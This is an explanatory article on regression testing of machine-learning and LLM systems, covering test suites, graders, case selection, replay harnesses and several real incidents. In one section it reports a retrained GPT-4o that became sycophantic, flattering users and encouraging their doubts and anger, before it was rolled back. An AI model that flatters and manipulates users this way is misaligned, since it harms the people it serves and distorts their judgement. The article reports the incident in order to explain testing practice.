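# Regression testing of deployed machine learning systems with fixed sets of test cases

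## What regression testing is and why machine learning makes it harder

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a system changes, to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version and is worse in a later one. Programmers have long tested for regressions because a repair in one place often breaks something in another, and because old faults come back, for instance when someone accidentally overwrites an earlier fix. Teams that run machine learning systems have adopted the practice, but it relies on assumptions that these systems do not meet.

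Regression testing is simple in ordinary software. For a function that calculates the refund due on a returned order, a programmer might store an input (a €60 order returned on day ten under a thirty-day policy) and the expected output (€60). After each change to the code, a program runs the function on the stored input and compares the result with the expected output. If the function now returns €54, the test fails and the programmer who made the last change looks for the mistake. When a customer reports a new bug, someone fixes it and adds the input that triggered it to the collection of tests.

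Regression testing of machine learning systems has the same parts as regression testing of ordinary software. A regression suite is a fixed, versioned set of cases that a team reruns after every change. Some teams call it a golden set. Each case is one recorded or written input, with any context it needs and a rule for judging the output. The oracle is the means of judging whether an output is acceptable, and it can be a rule, a reference answer, a person or a model. A language model used as an oracle is called a grader. The baseline is the version in use, and the candidate is the changed version that may replace it. Replaying a case means sending its stored input to a running system and recording what the system does. The harness is the software that runs the cases, calls the system and applies the oracle.

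OpenAI's developer tutorial *Evals API Use-case* (2025) demonstrates a full regression test with ten cases. The system under test is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots, which condenses a list of phone notifications into one. To set a baseline, the tutorial runs ten stored lists through the model, and a second model labels each summary correct or incorrect. The developer then deliberately worsens the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every input, by asking for summaries that are longer than necessary. On the rerun, the score falls far below the baseline. This regression is easy to detect because the change to the prompt is blatant and affects every case.

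### Three assumptions that fail

The refund test works because the function gives the same output every time, a wrong output means a bug, and an edit to the refund code doesn't affect the rest of the shop's software. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, attribute the difficulty with machine learning to the fact that an algorithm derives the logic from data, whereas a person writes the logic of ordinary software. As a result, nobody can point to the line that produced a bad answer. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, added that when developers use an LLM over the internet through a provider's interface (an API), the provider may update the model without telling them, so the tester does not know it has changed.

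Tests of ordinary software are sometimes flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with the code unchanged. With LLMs, such variation is routine. Some of it is deliberate, since the model picks each next word partly at random. But Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, points out that outputs can differ even with the randomness setting at zero, because of hardware arithmetic and the way a server groups requests into batches. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, found that sending one small model the same 3,380 benchmark questions in a different order flipped 1.72% of the graded answers between right and wrong. Special numerical routines reduced that figure to zero, but a team that rents its model from a provider cannot choose which routines it uses.

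Exact comparison with a stored answer can fail even if the model is perfectly repeatable, because a good reply can be worded in more than one way. "Your refund will arrive within five days" and "Expect the money in five days or less" are equally good replies. Tests of numerical machine learning code face a mild form of this problem. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers accept any result within a set tolerance of the expected one. A numerical tolerance can't be applied to the wording of a reply, so the test oracle has to evaluate its meaning.

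In the refund function, one failed case is enough reason to inspect the code. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASPER* that this inference does not hold for systems built on LLMs, because a new version can be better overall and still get wrong some cases that the old one got right (each of these is a negative flip). Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, showed how common such losses can be. They asked successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, putting each question to each model 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three benchmarks, by 2.3, 7.3 and 1.9 percentage points. But on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions, the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant. Xu and Wu had picked benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so a suite of mostly easy cases would probably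 show smaller shares.

A failure on one case may therefore be noise, a real loss that came with a larger gain, or a fault that someone should fix. The total score is too coarse to distinguish these. Muse and colleagues favour an intermediate level, where the team scores slices, which are groups of cases that share a property such as topic or language. The test fails when at least one slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

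Programmers also expect a local edit to have local effects, but they have little reason to expect this of a prompt, because every line of it goes into the model for every answer. Commey added the same block of generic rules to the prompts for two tasks without changing the model, Qwen 2.5. Passes rose from 4 out of 30 to 22 on extracting data in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. With Llama 3, the same rules raised both scores slightly, from 0 to 2 on extraction and from 19 to 22 on question answering. These are small tests with one run per case, and Commey wrote the prompts, tasks and checks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other systems. But the fall from 26 to 9 is hard to attribute to chance, and someone who tested only the extraction task would have missed it and released the rules.

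### What sets off a run

Because effects spread this way, teams have reason to run the suite even after changes, such as retraining, that seem unrelated to its test cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they may have helped make the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

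In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, telling it to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. The company ran a broader set of evaluations only when it was investigating users' complaints. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

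When a product uses a model hosted by a provider, the provider decides when the old version is retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports an interval of about 12 months between these forced replacements at one company with over a dozen LLM products. The new version is often better on average but still fails some cases that the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini Flash Lite as judges of search results. The newer version scored higher overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly.

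Many assistants look up documents and pass them to the model with the question, so adding documents also changes the system. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) kept the model, the prompt and the retrieval settings fixed and added documents to the collection. Average quality could stay almost the same while some answers improved and others got worse.

People are most likely to overlook changes to the serving software, the program that runs the model on its hardware. Rane switched on a cache that holds the model's intermediate results at lower numerical precision. Accuracy stayed within one point, but 3.36% of graded answers flipped, about twice as many as reordering had produced. Replacing the whole engine can change accuracy far more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,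 varied by 16.6 points across five engines with the same prompts and hardware.

Many teams may not test after such changes. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 code changes on GitHub that matched the retirement of a commercial model. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. Messages are a poor record of what a team tested, but only 11% of the changes added a check or an evaluation line to the code. Kim also estimates that 82% of the moves away from already retired models came after the shutdown date, which leaves little time for careful comparison.

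### A frozen suite for regulated software

The case for a standing test suite is stronger where a regulator or auditor may ask how a team judged an update. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes such a suite for assistants inside products such as clinical research platforms. The team freezes a small selection of its existing tests of factual accuracy, policy, privacy and bias, chosen to represent core workflows and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates or ranking of retrieved documents changes, and after a major update to the documents themselves. The harness compares the results with earlier baselines under the same oracles. It allows rewording but counts a weakened refusal or a new factual error as a regression.

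Zhou's list of triggers omits serving software, which Rane's measurements suggest should be included. Zhou's advice on running fewer tests is more doubtful. Zhou would run the full suite when a team switches provider, but allows that minor prompt tweaks might need only part of it. Most people would consider the Claude Code line a minor prompt tweak, yet it led Anthropic to promise a broad suite of evaluations for every change to that prompt. Zhou sets no pass marks and acknowledges that the framework has not yet been evaluated across several organisations.

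Scheduled test runs are useful alongside any other triggers because they can catch changes that nobody announced. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends running the suite on a schedule and on every change to the assistant's configuration, and adding a case after each production incident.

### Other tests of the same system

Teams also test these systems in other ways, which answer different questions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* phrases the question for a regression suite as "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?" A benchmark is a shared set of tasks for comparing models. It shows a buyer how capable a model is in general, but its questions were not chosen with the buyer's product in mind. A held-out test set consists of examples kept back from training, which developers use to check whether what a model has learned carries over to new data. Such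 a set normally resembles the training data, whereas a regression suite often contains many past failures.

The remaining methods need live users or live attackers. Monitoring shows what is going wrong in the running system, after users have already encountered it. In a canary release, a team first gives the candidate a small share of traffic to see whether it does enough damage to call off the rollout. An A/B test splits users between two versions to find out which serves them better, and may take weeks. In red teaming, people or other models deliberately attack the system to find out what a hostile user could make it do. Zhou would turn a selection of the successful attacks into new cases for the suite.

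Passing several of these tests at once still proves little. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's evaluations on stored inputs generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release tracked sycophancy.

### The 400-case example

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant built on an LLM and tests it with a regression suite of 400 cases, 80 of them about refunds. The baseline gets 360 right, or 90%. That is low for a pure regression suite, since Anthropic recommends a pass rate near 100% for those. This suite is a mixture of 360 cases that can get worse and 40 that can only stay wrong or improve.

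The team now has a candidate. It gets 364 cases right, or 91%.

The candidate's net gain of four cases isn't enough to decide whether to ship it. The candidate could have repaired four cases and broken none, or repaired 40 and broken 36, and all 36 could be about refunds. The gain could also be luck, since at the rate Rane measured, about seven answers in 400 would flip if the team only sent the cases in a different order.

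## How the cases are chosen, labelled and maintained

A 91% pass rate on 400 cases is hard to interpret without knowing where the cases came from. Suppose the support team's suite holds 160 past failures, 120 conversations picked at random from last quarter's traffic, and 120 cases that staff wrote, built from templates or generated with a model. The baseline passes 156, 96 and 108 of these respectively, for a total of 360, or 90%. Only the result on the randomly picked conversations is evidence of how often the assistant serves real customers well, and it suggests a rate of about 80%.

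### Where cases come from

Many teams start with past failures. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, recommends reading logged conversations to find out how a product fails, then writing a test for each important failure. Each such test checks one behaviour well. For example, if a shop's assistant once promised a refund on a gift card, which the shop doesn't allow, replaying that conversation will show whether a later version makes the same promise.

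The pass rate on past failures, 156 out of 160, mostly measures how many old faults the team has repaired. It doesn't estimate live quality, because the team picked conversations that had gone wrong and then worked on the assistant until they went right. The pass rate can also mislead a team that is thinking of switching models. The team adjusted its prompt until the baseline passed these conversations, so another model that is just as good with live customers will probably pass fewer of them.

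A test set built from past failures also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes work with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The team already added examples to its benchmarks after each round of bug fixes, but it found many previously unknown bugs in one session of about five hours with a more systematic method.

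A random sample of real traffic can be used to estimate a rate, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. A result of 96 out of 120, for example, has a margin of about seven percentage points either way. Such a sample can easily miss rare problems. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 200 has a 55% chance of not appearing in a sample of 120.

When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 models as detectors of toxic comments, only 41 of the 1,000 comments they sampled from a public platform were toxic. A detector that labelled every comment harmless would have been 95.9% accurate. For discussions on GitHub, they gathered 74 known toxic threads and added 100 harmless ones. This set has enough toxic threads to study, and 90% of the regressions were on those threads, but it can't be used to estimate how often a detector errs on GitHub as a whole.

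A sample also represents only the traffic it came from. When Ma and colleagues moved from one OpenAI model to its successor, average accuracy rose by 11.8 points on the platform comments and fell by 16.8 points on the GitHub threads. A public dataset of customer questions would therefore be a weak substitute for the company's own logs.

According to Anthropic, the video-editing software company Descript keeps separate suites for measuring quality and for catching regressions. A team with a single suite can get much the same benefit by recording the source of every case and reporting results on the random sample separately. OpenAI advises companies to sample their logs on a schedule, send ambiguous or costly cases to experts, and add the experts' judgements to the evaluation set. The team has to keep the cases sent to experts out of the random sample, because they are harder than average and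 would lower its estimate of live quality.

Experts can also write cases from scratch. This is the only way to test a rule, such as a returns policy that takes effect next month, before any customer has run into it. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends a mix of typical, unusual and adversarial cases. Expert-written cases can show whether the assistant follows a policy in the situations the experts thought of, but not how common those situations are. If the experts also built the system, their cases may miss the same problems they overlooked when building it.

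The same OpenAI guide suggests using a model to generate varied test data. A model can quickly produce fifty phrasings of a complaint about a late parcel, for example. But Latitude, a vendor of evaluation tools, warns that synthetic cases miss failures the developers did not anticipate. This is plausible because the developers write the instructions for generating the cases. Someone also has to check the expected answers. If the generating model supplies those too, a pass may mean only that the assistant's answer matches that model's.

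### CheckList and its templates

The more systematic method the Microsoft team tried was CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed in 2020 for the classifiers and question-answering models of the time. Testers start by drawing a table with a row for each capability the task needs, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. They then try to fill every cell where a test makes sense.

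A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple inputs with known answers that all test one behaviour. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", listed words for each slot and generated every combination, including "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial sentiment classifier got 76.4% of these sentences wrong. A language model can suggest words for the slots, and the tester then sorts them.

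An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's model failed 20.8% of the time. They counted a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1. A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" should never make a tweet more positive, but adding negative phrases like this raised Google's score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

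For the support assistant, a minimum functionality test might be thirty simple questions about the length of the returns window. An invariance test could change the customer's name and check that the refund stays the same. A directional test could move a return from day ten to day forty under the thirty-day policy, which should turn a refund into a refusal. Invariance tests need no expected answer, so a team can run them on unlabelled conversations, but an assistant that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

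Templates can expose a weakness that ordinary test data misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on film reviews. The model was 91.5% accurate on review sentences with a negation, but it failed 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

Ribeiro and colleagues studied whether the method helps people who are new to a task. They divided 18 participants into three groups of six and gave each participant two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions, using only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per participant.

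| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty but added less than one bug per person, and groups of six are too small to confirm that difference. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new rater who had written no tests reached nearly the same totals.

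A template that generates many cases can have too much weight in a regression suite's total score. If the support team added 198 variants of one sentence to its 400 cases, a third of the total score would depend on that sentence. Scoring the variants together as one test with its own pass mark would be better. The failure rate on a template covers only sentences built from that template and its word lists, and customers may seldom write that way.

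### Slices and expected answers

Teams usually define slices by properties they have already recorded. A case can belong to several slices, so a refund request in Spanish counts under both refunds and Spanish. Ma and colleagues used labels that came with the GitHub threads. Threads whose toxicity was aimed at code made up 21.6% of the toxic threads but 33.3% of the regressions among them. Severely toxic threads made up 54.1% of the toxic threads and 66.7% of the regressions. With only 74 toxic threads, these gaps are suggestive at best, but a developer could use them to decide what to investigate. Many datasets have no such labels, so someone has to add them by hand.

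Defining the slices before the candidate runs is sensible, because anyone who searches through enough groupings afterwards will find one that got worse by chance. Scores on very small slices are also noisy, since one changed answer in a slice of five cases moves the score by 20 points.

For free text, the expected answer is usually a description of acceptable behaviour, which Latitude recommends writing in plain language. For the day-forty return, it might be "Explains that the thirty-day window has closed, offers no refund, stays polite." OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* recommends that a subject-matter expert label the outputs, starting with a good or bad rating and a written critique. The critique is worth the extra time because it records why an answer was bad, which the next person needs to know when a new reply is bad in a slightly different way.

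If two support managers label the same cases separately, their disagreements will often come from gaps in the policy. For example, they might disagree about whether to allow a refund when a parcel arrives late. The policy's owner can settle the question, and the team then writes the ruling into the case. If both replies are acceptable, the case should accept both. A case nobody can agree on is better left out, since its result would depend on who labelled it.

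### Versions, corrections and retirement

Latitude recommends recording a stable identifier, the expected behaviour, metadata and the full input for each case. The full input includes the earlier conversation, any retrieved documents and the definitions of the tools the assistant can call. Ma and colleagues argue for tracking prompt and model versions too, because the prompt and the model interact. On the platform comments, a prompt with detailed instructions did best with four successive models, but with the fifth it scored 8.7 points lower than a prompt that gave two examples.

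Some cases need correcting, either because the label was wrong from the start or because the right answer has changed. If the shop shortens its returns window to fourteen days, a system that correctly refuses a refund on day twenty will fail a case still labelled with the old answer. Other cases should be removed, for instance when they concern a product the company no longer sells or duplicate another case.

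Statsig's *Offline evaluation datasets* also recommends retiring trivial items and adding fresh samples from the logs, monthly for volatile tasks and quarterly for stable ones. Retiring trivial items makes sense in a set that measures quality, because a case every version passes adds nothing to a comparison. But an easy pass is a poor reason to remove a case from a regression suite. If the assistant has answered a question about opening hours correctly for a year, the question is still worth asking, because the team would want to know at once if the answer became wrong. Repeated use does make a suite less useful in other ways.

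An unrecorded edit to the suite can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose six expected answers in the 400-case suite were wrong, and the harness therefore failed six good replies from the baseline. Someone fixes the labels after the baseline's run but before the candidate's. The candidate scores 364 against the recorded 360, an apparent gain of four. With the corrected labels, the baseline would have scored 366, so the candidate is two cases worse. Similarly, if the team retires ten cases that the baseline fails, the baseline's score rises from 90% to 92.3% although the assistant hasn't changed.

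To keep results comparable, the team can give the suite a new version number after every edit and compare two systems only on the same version. Statsig recommends changing the grader's version at the same time. When only a label has changed, the team can regrade the baseline's stored replies against the new label without running the baseline again. When the input has changed, the simplest approach is to treat the edited case as a new one, with a new identifier, and run both systems on it. Retired cases should stay in the archive so that people can still interpret old results.

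### Choosing which cases to run

In ordinary software, tools can record which files each test depends on and rerun only the tests affected by an edit. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried such a tool on 48 updates to robot controllers that learn from experience. The tool selected no tests when it checked source code for changes, because retraining had left the code identical. It selected every test when it checked the files of learned parameters, because those files always change.

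Leaving out cases because a model seems reliable on them is also risky. Ma and colleagues ran their toxicity detectors 20 times on each input, and in 63.8% of regressions the model had given the same label every time.

A better shortcut depends on which part of the run is expensive. For many classifiers it is the judging. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, give the example of a hospital model that predicts readmission to intensive care, where a physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction. Their method runs the old and new versions on every input and ranks the inputs so that the physician sees likely regressions first. The ranking blends four signals:

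- how close the input lies to known regressions in a labelled validation set;
- how far the predicted probability moved;
- whether the prediction crossed, or came near, the boundary between the two classes;
- how much the similar examples in the training data changed.

The method weights each signal by how well it finds regressions in the validation set. Srinivasan and Raphael scored the rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For *n* inputs containing *m* regressions at positions *T*₁ to *T*ₘ in the list,

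APFD = 1 − (*T*₁ + … + *T*ₘ)/(*nm*) + 1/(2*n*).

A random order scores about 0.5, because the average regression is then halfway down the ranking. RiskBlend averaged between 0.86 and 0.96 on four datasets, so the average regression was 4% to 14% of the way down. It scored higher than every method it was compared with in all 80 combinations of dataset, update and classifier. A perfect ranking still scores below 1, and the maximum is 0.93 for the credit-card data, where 14% of inputs regress.

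The blend may be more elaborate than necessary. It is meant to find negative flips, which can occur only where the two versions disagree, but Srinivasan and Raphael did not compare it with simply listing the disagreements. Apart from random order, the rival methods ranked inputs using only the new version. When they removed one signal at a time, removing the boundary signal worsened the ranking most, by 0.03 to 0.07, and removing the probability signal slightly improved it. They tested only tabular data with simulated updates, and they report that the method is less effective when regressions are very sparse.

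The same idea applies to the support assistant. Generating 400 replies takes little time, but judging them at five minutes each would take a person about 33 hours. The reviewer could skip every case where the two versions' replies are the same in substance and the baseline reply has already been judged. Such a case can't have become worse unless whoever compares the replies overlooks a difference.

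For agents that work through long tasks, the main expense in testing is running the system. CASPER, a method by Muse and colleagues, addresses this for a programming agent tested on 500 real software issues. It needs one full run of the baseline with complete logs, from which it computes ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of steps spent on testing. A search algorithm then sorts the issues into 52 to 60 slices, so that the agent handled the issues in each slice in similar ways and with mostly the same outcome.

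After a change, CASPER runs one to four issues from each slice, 52 to 240 in total. A classifier trained on other changes predicts which slices have become worse, and CASPER ranks those first. Muse and colleagues measured how quickly a developer working down the list would find the regressed slices, and CASPER did 8% to 49% better than a random order. The comparison is somewhat favourable to CASPER, because random order was the only baseline and the figures come from the best of twelve variants for each change.

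The classifier also missed between 12% and 34% of the regressed slices when tested on a change it had not trained on. It did worst on an upgrade from one Claude model to another, where only 7 of 52 slices had regressed. Muse and colleagues counted any rise in failures as a regression, so some of the slices the classifier missed may have got worse only by chance. A team could reasonably use CASPER for early warning after small edits, but would still need the full suite before a release. One small edit among the test changes, mainly to the prompt's instructions for submitting finished work, lowered the share of issues solved from 56.4% to 50.6% and made 28 of 52 slices worse.

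When a system has separate parts, a team can test the part that changed. Qin and colleagues studied simulated robots that chain four controllers, for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. They first let the old and new versions of a controller each attempt the whole task alone. If the success rates differed by at least ten points, they accepted or rejected the update on that basis. Otherwise they ran the full chain.

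This halved the cost of testing and gave the right verdict on 39 of the 48 updates, while running the full chain every time got 36 right. It missed 9 of the 24 real regressions, and the full chain missed 12. The full chain could be wrong because it tolerated drops of up to five points, whereas the reference verdict counted any drop. The difference of three updates could easily be due to chance, and with 30 trials per test instead of 100, the full chain did better, by 85% to 75%.

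These figures come from a single task, fitting a peg into a hole with two arms. On a second task, opening a door, Qin and colleagues found that a placing controller succeeded 80% of the time on its own. When they added it to a chain that always failed at an earlier step, the chain's success rate stayed at zero. A good result for one part therefore does not predict how the whole system will perform if other parts always fail before that part can do its job.

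## How a stored case is replayed against a running system

One of the support team's 400 test cases comes from a real conversation on 3 March. A customer wanted to return something, and the assistant found two orders on the account and asked which one they meant. The customer replied, "The second one." The assistant looked up that order, a €60 kettle delivered on 21 February, read the returns policy and issued a refund through the shop's payment system. The refund was correct because the customer asked for it ten days after delivery, within the thirty-day window. On 1 June, the team wants to know whether a candidate version of the assistant with a new prompt would still handle this request correctly.

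### From storage to recorded output

The harness loads the case and recreates the situation by setting up a test account with the two orders and setting the date to 3 March. It then builds the request as the live software would, from the candidate's prompt, the conversation so far, the passages from the returns policy and a description of each tool. A tool is any function outside the model that the assistant can call, such as the order lookup or the payment system.

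The model responds with either text for the customer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness supplies a result and calls the model again, repeating this until the model writes its final reply. The harness saves the reply, every tool call with its arguments, any errors and the settings of the run. The oracle uses this record to judge the run.

Any difference between the baseline's run and the candidate's run could affect the result, not only the change the team wants to test. The harness therefore has to keep everything else fixed, or at least log it.

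| What can differ | What the harness does | How it could spoil the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Requests a dated version and logs the one that answered | The provider updates the model, and the team blames its prompt |
| Prompt | Saves the full text it sent, with all blanks filled in | A holiday notice appears in one run but not the other |
| Sampling settings | Sends the same randomness setting and length limit both times | A shorter limit cuts off the reply before it mentions the refund |
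| Retrieved documents | Supplies the stored policy passages | The shop has since shortened its returns window |
| Tools | Supplies the stored descriptions and results | The order lookup now lists the kettle as refunded |
| Clock | Sets the date to 3 March | On 1 June the return is on day 100, so a refusal would be correct |
| Server path | Logs which server and serving software answered | A fault on one server looks like random variation |

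What to hold constant during a replay depends on the change being tested. A team testing a new way of searching the policy pages has to let the search run, so it would freeze only the pages.

Fixing a setting can also hide a regression. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, but users complained and the company reversed the change a month later. A harness that set the effort to high in every request would have overridden the new default and shown no loss. It is safer to leave such settings at the product's default and log the value.

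Elapsed time can matter as much as the date. Later that March, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, and the company took over a week to find the cause. A harness that sends the turns of a conversation seconds apart would not trigger this bug. It would have to wait more than an hour between turns or advance the clock that the software reads.

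### A test copy or the production path

The team can send its requests either to a test copy, a separate installation of the same software, or to the production servers that handle real customers. On a test copy, the team can set the date, load invented accounts and repeat a run as often as it likes. But a test copy usually lacks the production system's routing, mix of hardware and load, and some faults arise only in production.

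Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that serve its models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally raised the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if the wrong server answered one message, it was likely to receive the follow-ups too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got bad answers repeatedly, while other users saw nothing wrong.

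The other two faults came from changes in late August to the software on Google's TPU chips. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a Thai or Chinese word could turn up in an English answer. The other was a compiler bug, exposed by new code for choosing the next word, that sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, because the bug depended on the model configuration, the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together), which operations ran before or after, and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

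Anthropic's routine checks missed all three. The company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and released changes to a small group of users first. It blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault doesn't always spoil the final answer. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation, which privacy controls slowed by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

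A single run of the 400-case suite would also have been weak evidence about the routing error. A run against a test copy with one correctly configured server would not have revealed it. In production, about three cases would have reached a wrong server at the initial rate of 0.8%, and some of those might have passed anyway. In the worst hour, 64 cases would have reached one. If the router sends all requests on a connection to the same server and the harness uses only one connection, the run would almost certainly have missed the wrong servers.

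Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run evaluations continuously in production. Repeated runs help with rare faults. At the 0.8% rate, four weeks of daily runs would produce about 90 misrouted answers, and a team that had logged which server produced each answer could compare failure rates between servers.

When cases are replayed through production, the harness must stop tool calls from reaching real accounts and keep test requests out of the usage statistics, and it can't control the load on the system. A reasonable compromise is to run the full suite on a test copy before each release and a smaller set through production every day. A team that rents its model has less choice, because even its test copy sends requests through the provider's production servers.

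### Conversations that depend on the old answers

The harness can't play back the kettle conversation as recorded, because the customer's second message answered a question from the old assistant. If the candidate instead asks whether the item is faulty, "The second one" makes no sense as a reply.

The simplest solution is to give the candidate a recorded conversation up to some customer message, including the old assistant's turns, and have it write only the next response. Every message in this fixed prefix fits what came before it, but the candidate never has to continue from its own earlier answers. The team can cut one conversation at several points to make several cases.

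Replaying a fixed conversation history can make a candidate look better than it is. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests 17 model configurations, both with the history each one builds itself and with a fixed history generated with GPT-5.5. On tasks where the user keeps revising the requirements, the average score was 61.3 with the models' own history and 75.4 with the fixed one. On tasks that depend on remembering an earlier constraint, the scores were 44.3 and 53.4. The history made almost no difference on tasks that test whether a model waits for authorisation before acting.

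The average on the revision tasks was 75.1 with all the assistant's answers removed from the history. The models' own earlier answers therefore seem to have misled them, for instance by repeating a budget that the user had since changed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the memory tasks with its own history, by 78.6 to 66.3. The scores come from single runs with one grader.

The harness can instead send the stored customer messages one at a time and let the candidate answer each. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 conversations in which a model's own answers replaced the recorded ones. In these, 23% of the recorded questions became invalid, most often because a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything in the conversation. For about a sixth of the invalid questions, the correct answer had changed.

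Even so, this method ranked the four models more accurately than fixed histories did. People who held 1,446 live conversations with the models judged a simple version of BERT slightly more accurate than the more elaborate GraphFlow, by 82.6% to 81.0%. GraphFlow scored higher with fixed histories, but using each model's own answers in the history produced the same ranking of all four models as the human judgements. These models could only copy passages from a text, so the 23% figure may not apply to a current assistant.

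Changing a single earlier assistant answer can change whether a case passes. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. For each earlier assistant answer, they replaced only that answer with a neutral acknowledgement and replayed the user's remaining messages. In 76 of the 157 conversations scored as simply right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

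Part of that effect is luck, since each conversation had about six chances to improve and some would have improved on a rerun anyway. But in a check on 40 conversations with one model, replacing an answer still helped more on average than rerunning the conversation unedited. The recorded assistant turns are therefore part of the test, and a team that records them again with a newer system has made a new case.

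A language model can also play the customer and respond to whatever the candidate writes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who worked through 165 customer-service tasks with an assistant. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and tended not to object when the assistant made a mistake. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people.

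The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the success rate of an assistant built on GPT-4o differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on which of two Claude models simulated the customer. A team that uses a simulated customer should keep the simulator's version constant, along with everything else in the table.

### Tools and actions that nobody can repeat

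If the harness replayed the kettle case with the real payment system, the customer would get a second refund. If it used the real order lookup, which now lists the kettle as refunded, a good assistant would refuse to pay again and fail the case. One remedy is to replay the case in a sandbox, a working copy of the shop's systems with invented accounts, which the harness resets before each case. Building a sandbox can be expensive when an assistant relies on many outside services.

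Programmers often replace real components with mocks, which have the same interface but return prepared answers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test LLM assistants by mocking both the language model and its tools.

In one test of an assistant for drivers, a mocked model greets the driver, offers to diagnose the car and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test then checks the trace, a log of what the assistant did, for a call to the booking tool with the right appointment and reason. It does not check the wording of the reply, so the engineers can run the same test in several languages.

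Mocking the model makes a test fast, cheap and repeatable, but the mocked turns can't expose a bad prompt because no model reads it. Mocking a tool means the test doesn't check whether the real tool would accept the call. Kohl and colleagues warn that when every component is a mock, a test reveals little about how the components work together. Their tests covered 96% of the driver assistant's code, but this figure includes only the program around the model and doesn't measure how the model behaves. Their evidence for the method's benefits is their own developers' experience, without a measured comparison.

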